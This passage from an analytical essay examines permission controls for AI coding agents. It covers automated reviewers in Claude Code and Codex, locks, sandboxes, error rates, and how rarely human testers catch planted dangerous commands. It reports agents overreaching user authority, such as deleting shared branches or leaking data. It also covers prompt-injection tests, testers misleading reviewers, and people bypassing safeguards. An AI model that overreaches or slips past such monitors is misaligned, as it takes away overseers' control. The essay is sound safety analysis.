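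There are reasons to expect some of it. Slides published by SoS-VO (2016), a network for research on the science of security, list what people have done when security rules conflicted with their work. People have sent documents to their home email, used Dropbox instead of the official file-sharing service, and turned documents into images to get them out. The list doesn't show how common these workarounds are. Lenovo's survey found widespread use of AI outside IT departments' control, but did not link it to locked gates.

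*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes the self-driving company Nuro, where engineers hated their coding agent's approval prompts but the company considered it too dangerous to let them skip permissions. One engineer, Kai Zhou, began building a filter that sent each action to a small model, approved the routine 90% and passed sensitive ones to a person over Slack. He abandoned it when Anthropic released auto mode.

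This resembles shadow security, although nothing suggests that he hid it. He was still unhappy with the prompts, but the ban may have led him to build something safer than bypass mode. This is a single story from Anthropic's own marketing, and less careful engineers may have found worse solutions that no company would advertise.

Users can also switch away from a locked agent more easily than from a locked machine, because a developer can install another agent in minutes. A rule inside Claude Code stops only Claude Code, so a company can limit this kind of bypass by putting the lock on whatever it wants to protect. For example, a code repository can reject direct pushes to the released version, whether they come from an approved agent, an unapproved one or a developer typing the command by hand.

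### When a lock is justified

A lock makes most sense for actions that are rare and catastrophic and that people can carry out safely another way. They need that other way because a lock also blocks legitimate actions.

Suppose 1 in 50 attempts to change a live database is a mistake that would waste 200 hours. Blocking the agent from doing it saves an average of four hours per attempt, if the lock works and the alternative catches the mistake. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the delay to the other 49:

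| Harm from a mistake | Delay to a legitimate change | Average saving per attempt | Average delay per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 hours | 30 minutes | 4 hours | About 30 minutes |
| 200 hours | 10 hours | 4 hours | 9.8 hours |
| 2,000 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours | 9.8 hours |

The lock is clearly worthwhile when people have a quick alternative, such as a colleague's review. If they have to wait 10 hours, the lock wastes more time than it saves unless a mistake would be far worse. A long wait also gives them a strong reason to work around the lock, which reduces the saving further.

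Locked gates suit rare actions better because people learn to get around an obstacle they meet every day. A block on erasing customer data may affect a developer once a year, whereas a block on installing packages could affect them several times a day. A sandbox or a list of checked packages suits package installation better than a block.

By this standard, disabling bypass mode is reasonable if the company also provides a way to leave long tasks running, such as a sandboxed mode or an automated reviewer. If only Manual mode remains, developers still have their strongest reason to bypass it. Dyson reports that HSE had anecdotal evidence that British operatives kept defeating interlocks despite enforcement, and that the practice often recurred in the same organisations. This evidence is weak, but it is what one would expect if enforcement left the original problem in place.

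Different teams also need different locked policies, because a policy strict enough for the people who run the payment system will probably be too strict for someone building a prototype. Codex lets administrators assign policies to groups, and Copilot allows exceptions for teams. Claude Code's server-managed settings apply to everyone in the organisation, so a company that wants separate rules has to deliver them another way.

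### A safe emergency override

The four delayed patients are a good argument for an override, but an override that is too easy to use becomes another form of bypass. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines a Japanese hospital where doctors could override drug alerts with a password. A password identifies the person and takes a little effort to enter, but someone who types it 10 times a day will soon do so without thinking.

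An override for an agent should cover one action and then expire. Copilot's ask rules already work this way, since each approval applies only once. Claude Code's hard denials are less satisfactory. Anthropic tells users who want to carry out a refused action to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. A user who switches to bypass mode for one command loses the reviewer for every action until they switch back, and a command run by hand may not appear in the agent's logs.

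The override also has to work outside working hours. If a second person must approve it, the company needs someone on call and a rule for what happens if nobody answers. When a failure is getting worse quickly, it may be better to let one named person act immediately, record the reason and have a colleague review the decision the next day. Irreversible actions, such as erasing the last backup, justify waiting for the second person.

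Someone should then count the overrides. If a team overrides a lock every week and the reviews find nothing wrong, the lock is probably blocking ordinary work and needs redesigning. Punishing people for justified overrides would send them back to unrecorded workarounds.

### How to find out whether bypass moves

A large company that plans to disable bypass mode could introduce the change to its teams in random order. One group would keep the mode for a few months, a second would lose it, and a third would lose it but gain a sandboxed mode for long tasks. Comparing the last two groups would show whether a usable alternative reduces workarounds.

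The company would have to count dangerous actions both inside and outside the locked agent, including those taken through commands people run by hand, other agents and personal accounts. Some of these would appear in network records and repository logs. Anonymous interviews could reveal others, and would also show whether people were afraid to admit them.

Dutch researchers used a stricter method, disguised observation, for *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals*. They collected data at four hospitals between 2014 and 2016 by watching people who didn't know the observer's real purpose. An employer would need clear ethical limits before doing the same to its developers, but it would learn more than it could from the locked agent's logs.

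Serious accidents may be too rare to compare within a few months, so the company could plant harmless imitations of dangerous commands, as Anthropic did with its testers, and count how many get through in each group. If the locked teams let fewer through in total across all routes, and finish their work about as quickly, the lock is stopping bypass. If their logs look cleaner but just as many commands get through, the lock is only moving bypass to other routes.

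## The view that software should take over routine approvals

A permission gate that users can't disable can guarantee that a prompt appears, but someone still has to read it. The newest view is that people shouldn't have to read routine prompts. Instead, an automated reviewer lets harmless actions run and refuses the rest.

An automated reviewer can check the two-hundredth command in a session as thoroughly as the first, because it doesn't get tired or have a deadline. It also rarely interrupts, so a user gains little by switching it off. A good enough reviewer would therefore remove most of the incentive to bypass it, require almost no effort from the user, and reduce the need for a lock.

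In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) argue that software should take over routine approvals for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. They say frequent prompts harm security because frustrated users switch to full access, write very broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. In OpenAI's internal traffic, a sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`. One user had pre-approved a command that starts a second Codex agent with no checks.

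The argument fails if the reviewer refuses too many harmless actions. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026), which tests whether automated reviewers follow what a user has authorised, warns that repeated false refusals may lead users to disable the reviewer or grant broader permissions. OpenAI accepted that its automated code reviewer would catch slightly fewer problems in return for fewer false alarms, because people bypass a defence that raises too many.

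### How auto mode reaches a decision

Claude Code's auto mode checks each action in a fixed series of steps and stops at the first step that produces a decision. Anthropic describes the steps in its documentation and in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

1. Deny rules, ask rules and narrow allow rules come first.
2. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no review, apart from a few protected files. Users can check these edits later through version control, which records every change.
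3. A fast filter looks at everything else. The reviewing model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the model looks at the same information again and reasons through it before deciding. This slower step clears most of the false alarms.
5. If the second judgement is also to block, the agent receives a reason and instructions to find a safer course without trying to get around the refusal.
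6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Auto mode resumes once the user approves an action.

In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches in the shared repository and tried to delete those that matched a pattern. Auto mode would block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. The agent could then delete just the local branches or ask the user.

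The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results because a file or web page may contain hostile instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about anything suspicious. The reviewer was worse at catching overreaching actions when Anthropic also showed it the explanations and results. It missed the fewest when it saw only the tool calls, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things users had plainly asked for.

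Because auto mode applies rules before the reviewer checks a command, it has to suspend very broad allow rules, such as one for any Python command. Anthropic notes that keeping them would hide the commands most capable of causing damage from the reviewer. Auto mode also suspends rules for package managers' run commands, which can start any script a project defines. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules will never be complete.

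The suspended rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode. Manual mode can therefore be less safe than auto mode for someone with a broad rule allowing Python commands, because those commands then run without a prompt or a review.

### The March 2026 error rates

In March 2026, Anthropic published results for three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees' sessions, used to measure the false block rate (the share of harmless actions that the reviewer stops). The second was 52 real cases of overreach, in which the agent tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. The third was 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

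| | Fast filter alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| False blocks per 1,000 harmless actions | 85 | 4 |

The second step greatly reduces false blocks but lets through more dangerous actions. Anthropic could have made the reviewer stricter by using only the filter, but a user with 1,000 reviewed actions a day would then have had about 85 false blocks instead of four, and might well have gone back to bypass mode.

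Those four false blocks would not necessarily interrupt the user, because the agent usually finds another way. If false blocks occurred independently, three in a row would happen about once in 16 million actions, and 20 in one session would take about 5,000 reviewed actions. But they probably come in clusters. If the reviewer hasn't been told that a company's storage service is trustworthy, it may refuse one upload after another. Anthropic says that repeated blocks usually mean the reviewer lacks this kind of context, and its configuration guide explains how to list trusted repositories and services.

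The 0.4% figure may also understate the rate at other companies, because Anthropic's employees know the product well. If the 10,000 calls included some that skip the reviewer, such as file reads, the rate among reviewed actions would be higher.

The 17% comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate for similar actions could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. The sample also includes only actions that an employee refused or that someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer may also miss more often.

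Suppose again that 1 in 2,000 actions is dangerous. For a user with 1,000 reviewed actions a day, a dangerous action would then get through about once every 12 days, or every 7 to 22 days given the uncertainty. That may be acceptable on a disposable copy of a project, but not on a live customer database.

Under the same assumption, only about 1 block in 11 would be correct, because in 2,000 actions the reviewer would block about eight harmless ones and usually the one dangerous one. This weakens Vorwerck's evidence that the reviewer is useful at the payroll software company Gusto, which is that roughly 10% of sessions included a refusal. With a 0.4% false block rate, sessions with 26 harmless reviewed actions each would produce the same 10% even if the agent never tried anything dangerous.

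### The August results

Before making auto mode the default, Anthropic had outside companies attack it. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic studied the attacks that succeeded and strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public.

Apollo then tested the reviewer on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The unseen attacks are better evidence because Anthropic could not have tailored its changes to them. Anthropic warns that the 7% applies only to this deliberately hostile set, not to ordinary work.

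Anthropic also compared real manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety system had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Harm counted as serious at 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a production database. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

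Auto mode was still optional, and the users who chose it may have been more experienced or had safer work than those who stayed with manual review. Some users also return to manual review when the stakes are high. One Gusto engineer leaves auto mode to work on production infrastructure and checks each action by hand. This would put more dangerous work in the manual group and make manual review look worse even if both gates were equally good.

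Looking only at flagged sessions could also make auto mode seem safer than manual mode when it isn't. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 20 involved serious unrequested harm. If the safety system flagged 317 manual sessions and 833 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful sessions would make up 6.3% of flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of flagged auto mode sessions, although the modes were equally safe. The system might flag more auto mode sessions because they run longer, or because it also flags attempts that the reviewer stopped. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

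The comparison therefore gives some reason to think that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but it doesn't show how much safer. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers also suggests that auto mode is safer. To measure the difference in real use, Anthropic could have randomly assigned half of its new users to the new default and counted serious harm across all sessions in both groups.

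### Sandboxes and their setup costs

A sandbox can also reduce prompts, because fewer actions inside it need approval. Claude Code's sandbox uses operating system features to let commands write inside the project while blocking network access by default. According to Anthropic, it cut permission prompts by 84% (InfoQ, 2026). At that rate, the job with 37 prompts in the earlier example would have about six.

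Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a sandbox has to restrict access to both files and the network. An agent with free network access could send out a private key it had read, and one with free access to files could escape the sandbox. Users can let sandboxed commands run without prompts. Anthropic also documents the option of keeping the usual prompts and using the sandbox as a second layer.

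The main drawback of sandboxing is setup. Anthropic describes it as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires the network breaks the isolation. A project that downloads packages, tests against a database and uploads a report could need three exceptions, and adding a new tool could require a fourth. Developers who tire of adding exceptions may make them too broad.

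An automated reviewer needs much less setup than a sandbox, but it makes mistakes. Anthropic acknowledges that any probabilistic defence will miss something. A working sandbox blocks every connection that isn't on its list, however harmless the request looks. But it doesn't check what happens inside its limits, so an agent can still ruin the project it is working on.

The sandbox and the reviewer work well together. In current versions of Claude Code, a sandboxed command can include a list of the internet hosts it needs. The reviewer judges the hosts along with the command, and approval gives only that command access to them. This saves the user some setup without leaving the connection open afterwards.

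### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex combines a sandbox and a reviewer more tightly. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the default sandbox typically limits the agent to the current workspace and turns the network off. The agent needs approval to go beyond those limits. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a mode in which a second agent answers these requests instead of the user. This mode doesn't change the sandbox's limits, and anything already allowed inside the sandbox runs without review.

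Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use. The sandbox handled 9,280 of them. The other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval, but the reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720.

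| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Runs without review | Reading, edits inside the project and actions covered by narrow allow rules | Anything the sandbox permits |
| What the reviewer sees | The user's messages and the agent's tool calls | The same, plus tool results and the agent's visible messages |
| Repeated refusals | Prompts return after 3 in a row or 20 in a session | Work on the current request stops after 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews |
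| If the user disagrees | The user can approve a blocked action so that the agent may retry it | The user can approve one retry, which the reviewer can still refuse |
| Broad allow rules | Suspended | OpenAI advises users to write narrow ones |

The reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. The remaining 0.9% is only a rough guide to its false block rate, because users also approve things they shouldn't. It missed 9.7% of synthetic overreaching actions, compared with 17% for auto mode, but these figures can't rank the two products because Anthropic's 52 cases were real and OpenAI's were artificial. Trębacz and colleagues also report that testers misled the reviewer into approving commands, and they don't expect such systems ever to offer firm guarantees.

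Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in content that an agent reads). Anthropic reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models in bypass mode, so there were almost no successful attacks for auto mode to prevent. Auto-review reduced the success rate more, from 19.03% when the OpenAI model had full access. The test mostly shows a difference between the models and is weak evidence about which reviewer is better.

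### From an option to the default

Anthropic introduced auto mode in March 2026 as an optional research preview for its Team plan, and still recommended using isolated environments. On 7 August it announced that auto mode would become the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The change took effect on 14 August, as Hall (2026) reported in *PSA*. Enterprise customers and those using Claude through its API or a cloud provider still had to opt in.

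In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other Claude apps on the same three plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which tracks the product's documentation, recorded auto mode as Claude Code's default on those plans in late August and on every plan by 12 November. Unattended runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions set up for US health-privacy rules. Users who had chosen another default keep it, though Claude Code may ask them once whether to switch. Administrators can turn auto mode off.

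The reviewer has also changed since March. It ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then and now runs on Sonnet 5 by default. Its rules used to block pushes straight to a project's main branch, but Anthropic now allows them unless something else about the push is dangerous. Claude Code also used to end an unattended run after repeated refusals, but now it withholds the refused action and the agent keeps working. The March error rates therefore describe an earlier version, and the August results did not include a new false block rate.

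The most direct test of this view would be whether fewer people bypass the gate now. Anthropic's figure of 25% of sessions starting in bypass mode dates from June, before the default changed, and the company has not published a later one. Internal use at the two companies is encouraging. Anthropic staff told the software developer Simon Willison that almost everyone there uses auto mode, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review accounts for most of the text Codex's desktop app processes at OpenAI. But employees may trust their own company's reviewer more than customers do.

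### Tests by outsiders

Both companies have a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. Anthropic says auto mode makes its models for long-running work more practical, and that Team and Enterprise customers who use it produce about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). A developer may also be tempted to make the reviewer too lenient, because customers see false blocks every day but rarely notice when the reviewer allows an action it should have blocked.

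Anthropic has published some unflattering results, though. It called the 17% "the honest number" and conceded that auto mode is arguably worse for anyone who carefully checks every action. Willison accepted in August that auto mode was better than constant prompts, but wanted more independent confirmation that it resists attacks. Two academic tests have found much higher error rates than Anthropic did, although neither sampled ordinary work.

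Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave the agent 128 server-administation tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the exact target, reach or risk was not. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8% of actions that changed something were edits inside the project, which skip the reviewer by design. Among the 160 actions the reviewer checked, it missed 70.3% of the overreaching ones and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

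On these tasks, the reviewer was about as likely to block an acceptable action as an overreaching one. Ji and colleagues chose the tasks to be ambiguous, and they say their results don't contradict Anthropic's 17%, which came from a very different kind of work. They also had to decide what each vague request authorised. Their test dates from April, before Anthropic's later improvements, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the reviewer after giving an agent vague instructions.

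Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how often tasks ended in harm:

| | No approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 682 tasks with a specific danger | 19.7% | 14.8% |
| 102 tasks with harm hidden inside a tool | 71.6% | 62.7% |

These modest improvements are not a fair measure of the product as sold, because the agent and the reviewer both ran on other companies' models and the tests without approval did not use Claude Code's harness. The researchers were also promoting their own system.

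However, their explanation for the misses is convincing. The effect of a command can depend on files the reviewer hasn't seen. For example, each project defines its own command for clearing out old build files, so the same command may delete only those files in one project but delete the source code in another.

The Caper system first runs a command in a sandbox with the network off. A reviewing model then gets a short report of what changed, and the system either keeps the result or restores the earlier state. With Caper as the reviewer inside Claude Code, 6.9% of the tasks with hidden harm ended badly. Caper blocked 2.0% of matching harmless tasks, compared with 3.9% for auto mode. The researchers built both Caper and the set of hidden-harm tasks, so other tests may be less favourable. Caper also can't undo anything that leaves the sandbox, so it is limited to actions that people can rehearse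 offline.

### Judging what the user agreed to

Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its reviewer had let through and found that the reviewer had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request), which does not clearly authorise overwriting the shared history of the code. In other cases, the reviewer treated the user's approval of an earlier, similar action as permission for the next one. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no fix that was worth its drawbacks.

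A person answering a prompt has an advantage over an automated reviewer because they know what they meant, while the reviewer has to infer it from a few messages. The right answer can also change while the action stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* gives the example of a refund that an agent may issue while it has delegated authority, but not after someone has withdrawn that authority.

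Anthropic's current rules require clearer consent. To lift a block, users must name the action and whatever makes it dangerous, such as the branch whose history the agent will overwrite. Their approval normally covers one action. This reduces guesswork but makes users type more. Limits that users set in conversation, such as "don't push", are less dependable because the reviewer rereads them in the transcript, and they can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long one. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any limit that has to hold.

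A reviewing model could instead refer every doubtful action to the user. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tried this with people who did not work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. The reviewing model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the user, including all seven that overreached. Participants approved those seven 46.1% of the time.

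Auto mode avoids much of this problem by sending most refusals back to the agent rather than the user. But after three refusals in a row it prompts the user, which relies on the same human judgement, and the prompt may be about an action that the reviewer was right to refuse.

### Less interruption, less supervision

According to Vorwerck, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than it did under the old default. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer who had begun building his own filter, usually keeps three or four sessions running and checks on them when he needs to. Wu, Wermke and colleagues cite research showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with something else. Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working rather than ask clarifying questions, so users have fewer chances to notice that it has misunderstood them.

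Some users may supervise an agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. Wu, Wermke and colleagues also cite usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users use automatic approval more often but interrupt the agent more often as well. That is a good sign, although the data don't show whether users interrupt in time to prevent harm.

Even if software misses fewer dangerous actions than a user would, it could let through more harm in total if people give their agents more to do. Suppose the software misses 17% of dangerous actions and an inattentive user misses 86.4%, as Anthropic's testers did. The agent would have to attempt about five times as many dangerous actions before total harm exceeded that under manual approval. Someone who goes from one supervised session to four that run overnight could plausibly reach that. For a careful user who misses only 20%, an increase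 of about 18% in attempted dangerous actions would be enough.

Several of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed leave hundreds of ordinary commands to the automated reviewer but still review the few actions that affect other people. Zhou checks the agent's comments on colleagues' code before they go out, and an engineering manager at Garner Health has told auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Engineers at Nuro also block the most dangerous deletion commands.

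## Do people stop dangerous actions when asked?

Engineers who let software handle routine commands and review a few risky ones themselves are counting on noticing when something is wrong. How often people notice matters to all four views. If users stop most dangerous actions, it makes sense to redesign permission prompts so that people keep them, to reserve users' effort for answering them, or to prevent users from turning them off. But if users stop very few, even a prompt that nobody bypasses protects very little, and a sandbox or an automated reviewer has to provide most of the protection.

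### Approval rates

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported a figure of 97%. Anthropic took this as a sign that many users were approving by reflex, but acknowledged that most prompts were probably for safe, routine commands.

Because most requests are harmless, even a careful user approves nearly all of them. Suppose, as before, that 1 in 2,000 prompted actions is dangerous. A perfect reviewer approves 99.95% of prompts, and a user who approves everything without reading it approves 100%. Two users who both approve 97% can also differ in how often they stop the dangerous action. One might refuse 60 in 2,000 at random, with a 3% chance of stopping it, while the other always includes it among the 60.

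When danger is this rare, nearly all refusals must have some other cause, and the likeliest is that the agent is doing the wrong job. In the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. (These answers cover every kind of intervention, including interrupting the agent between prompts.)

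The rise from 93% to 97% is just as hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, newer models may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the two counts may have covered different users.

### An experiment with 1,053 testers

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which actions were dangerous, so Anthropic ran a study with planted dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

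The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. Auto mode's reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and that testers refused six that the reviewer allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
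| Reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the person and the reviewer both had to approve every command, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, which is only 0.6 percentage points more than the reviewer alone.

Testers caught six of the 116 commands that the software reviewer missed. They would have caught about 16 if they had spotted these as often as they spotted the others, and the gap is probably too large to be chance. The testers and the software seem to have missed many of the same commands, perhaps because some commands look harmless to both, so the testers were an especially weak backup for the reviewer's mistakes.

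The prompts would also have taken a lot of the user's time. If one action in 2,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds, a user working alongside the reviewer would spend nearly 490 hours reading about 350,000 prompts to stop one dangerous action that the reviewer had missed. This estimate rests on only six cases, so the true figure could easily be half or twice that. Without a reviewer, the same user would stop one dangerous action about every 20 hours.

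All of this assumes the user pays as little attention as the average tester. A user who caught 80% of the reviewer's misses would raise the combined catch rate to 97.8%. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves, but that is good advice only for people who read permission prompts far more carefully than the testers did.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. Anthropic presents this as people getting worse over time, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Testers who approve everything instantly get through more prompts, so they may be overrepresented in that group.

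The initial 17% catch rate matters more than the later drop. Testers approved about five in six of the dangerous commands early in the session, before many prompts had worn them down, so fatigue can explain only a small part of why they caught so few.

### Would users do better on their own projects?

With 1,053 testers, the catch rate for similar people doing similar work is probably between 12% and 16%. Developers at work may differ from these testers, which is a larger source of uncertainty than sampling error.

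People working on their own code might do better than the testers, who had no code of their own to lose and would have faced little consequence for a bad approval. Salerno and colleagues found that practitioners adjust how closely they watch an agent to how risky the task feels, and a throwaway test project probably doesn't feel risky. Anthropic doesn't report how much programming experience the testers had. Someone who rarely uses a command line may not recognise a command that would alarm a systems administrator.

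The test was easier than real work in other ways too. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, and the commands were clearly dangerous. Many dangerous commands in real work are harder to recognize. For example, one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected includes `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the script contains.

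Anthropic ran the study on its own product, and the choice of commands may have favoured its reviewer. The reviewer missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, compared with 17% of the real overreaching actions in Anthropic's March test. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the reviewer stopped in the experiment, and a reviewer could catch every dangerous command by blocking everything. But if the testers and the reviewer were equally good at catching dangerous commands, only an extremely favourable selection could produce a result of 800 against six.

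In other experiments, people caught far more:

| Experiment | Share of requests that people should have refused | Share of those they refused |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One prompt per session | 13.6% |
| Players of the browser game | About 34% | 66.3% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 50% | 45.0% |

In Yan's experiment, one group of 34 people had to decide on all 18 actions themselves, without a reviewing model. They were fairly good at refusing actions that looked harmful but poor at refusing those that were merely unrequested. They refused 79% of the time when the agent tried to post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12% of the time when it tried to call the airport to confirm a flight. Neither action was part of the task, but the call was unlikely to hurt anyone.

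In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) had 80 unpaid volunteers judge an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. The 20 who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of the unsafe requests and 8% of the harmless ones. The 45% is better than it looks, because many of the requests were unsafe only given earlier steps that the prompt didn't show.

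These tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but participants in the last two experiments and players of the browser game saw bad requests often enough to start looking for them. Anthropic's testers saw only one, in a session that could run past 50 prompts, while they were trying to finish a coding job. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of how compromised agents deceive their users, argues that delegating a task shifts people from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?"

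Real work is closer to Anthropic's test in this respect, and dangerous requests are probably even rarer there. The higher catch rates are therefore better evidence of what people can catch when they are looking for danger than of what they catch during ordinary work.

### What habituation explains

Habituation to security warnings was a known problem long before AI agents. The usual explanation is that the brain forms a model of a warning the first time it appears. When a similar warning appears, the brain automatically compares it with that model, and if they match, the person relies on the model instead of looking again.

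*Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments on how people respond to repeated warnings. In the first, 15 people lay in a brain scanner for about half an hour a day on five consecutive days while a camera tracked their eyes. Each day they saw 260 images of warnings and ordinary software, with each warning appearing four times, and rated the warnings' severity. Activity in the brain's visual areas fell with each repetition. The average number of points on which their eyes rested fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Attention partly recovered overnight, but not enough to offset the decline.

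Unlike Anthropic's, this design could separate habituation from tiredness, because it included images that participants had never seen before. Tiredness should weaken the response to every image, but habituation only to the repeated ones. However, participants saw 160 warnings in half an hour, which nobody does at work, and the experiment measured their attention, not what they did.

The second experiment measured behaviour. Every weekday for three weeks, 102 students downloaded three apps from what they believed was an independent app store and ranked them. Before each download, a warning listed the permissions the app wanted. The researchers had told the students never to install an app that asked for any of four permissions, such as deleting their photos or recording audio at any time, and had tested them on the list. The students saw about five warnings a day on their own phones, and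 37% contained a forbidden permission.

At first, students refused 87% of the forbidden apps. After three weeks, that fell to 55% among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings kept changing in appearance.

Habituation is a good explanation for the difference between the two groups, because students were randomly assigned their warnings. It may not explain the whole decline. Students who refused an app had to find another, and those who ignored a warning saw nothing bad happen. Some may have still read the warnings but decided they didn't matter. The German machine operators who came to feel safe beside an open guard had similar experiences.

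The students and Anthropic's testers showed surprisingly similar declines. In Vance and colleagues' statistical model, each additional unchanging warning lowered the odds that a student would refuse a forbidden app by about 2.7%. Over 50 warnings, that reduces the odds to about a quarter of their initial value. The testers' drop from 17% to 5% is about the same reduction in odds. The match may be partly luck, since the students took about ten days to see 50 warnings and the testers saw them in one session.

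The students started at 87% and the testers at 17%. The students knew exactly what to look for and encountered it often, while the testers had no list and no particular reason to expect danger. If repetition lowers performance by a similar amount in both settings, it can't explain this gap.

A 2013 study by Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, described in Vance and colleagues' review of the field, is closer to the testers' situation. The researchers showed people the same dialog many times in quick succession and then changed its message. Only 14% immediately noticed. Anthropic's testers also had to spot one changed message in a series of similar ones, and 13.6% refused it.

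*A Meta-Study on Replication Papers in Usable Security & Privacy* (2026) describes a 2019 attempt by Busse and colleagues to repeat an experiment on habituation to security warnings. The attempt did not reproduce the original data, but it also paid participants an incentive and used a different statistical test. The original effect may be fragile, or people may pay more attention when money depends on it. The second explanation would be encouraging for prompts that protect something the user values.

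### Browser warnings that people heeded

Web browsers provide the best evidence that people can respond well to a security prompt. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings that Firefox and Chrome showed to real users in spring and summer 2013. Each warning filled the page, and the user could leave or click through to the site.

| Warning | Clicked through in Firefox | Clicked through in Chrome |
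|---|---|---|
| The site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| The site may be trying to steal passwords | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| The browser cannot verify the site's identity (SSL warning) | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Users heeded between 77% and 93% of the warnings about malicious software and password theft, but only 30% of Chrome's SSL warnings. Chrome shows an SSL warning when a site's security certificate has expired, doesn't match the site's name or comes from an issuer the browser doesn't trust.

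False alarms are probably an important reason for the difference. Google's list of malicious sites was almost always right, but SSL warnings often appeared because a site's owner had made a mistake. Akhawe and Felt cite earlier work in which 20% of the thousand most popular secure sites set off a false warning. Users who have repeatedly clicked through such warnings without harm have good reason to ignore the next one.

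The gap between Chrome and Firefox on SSL warnings has several other possible causes:

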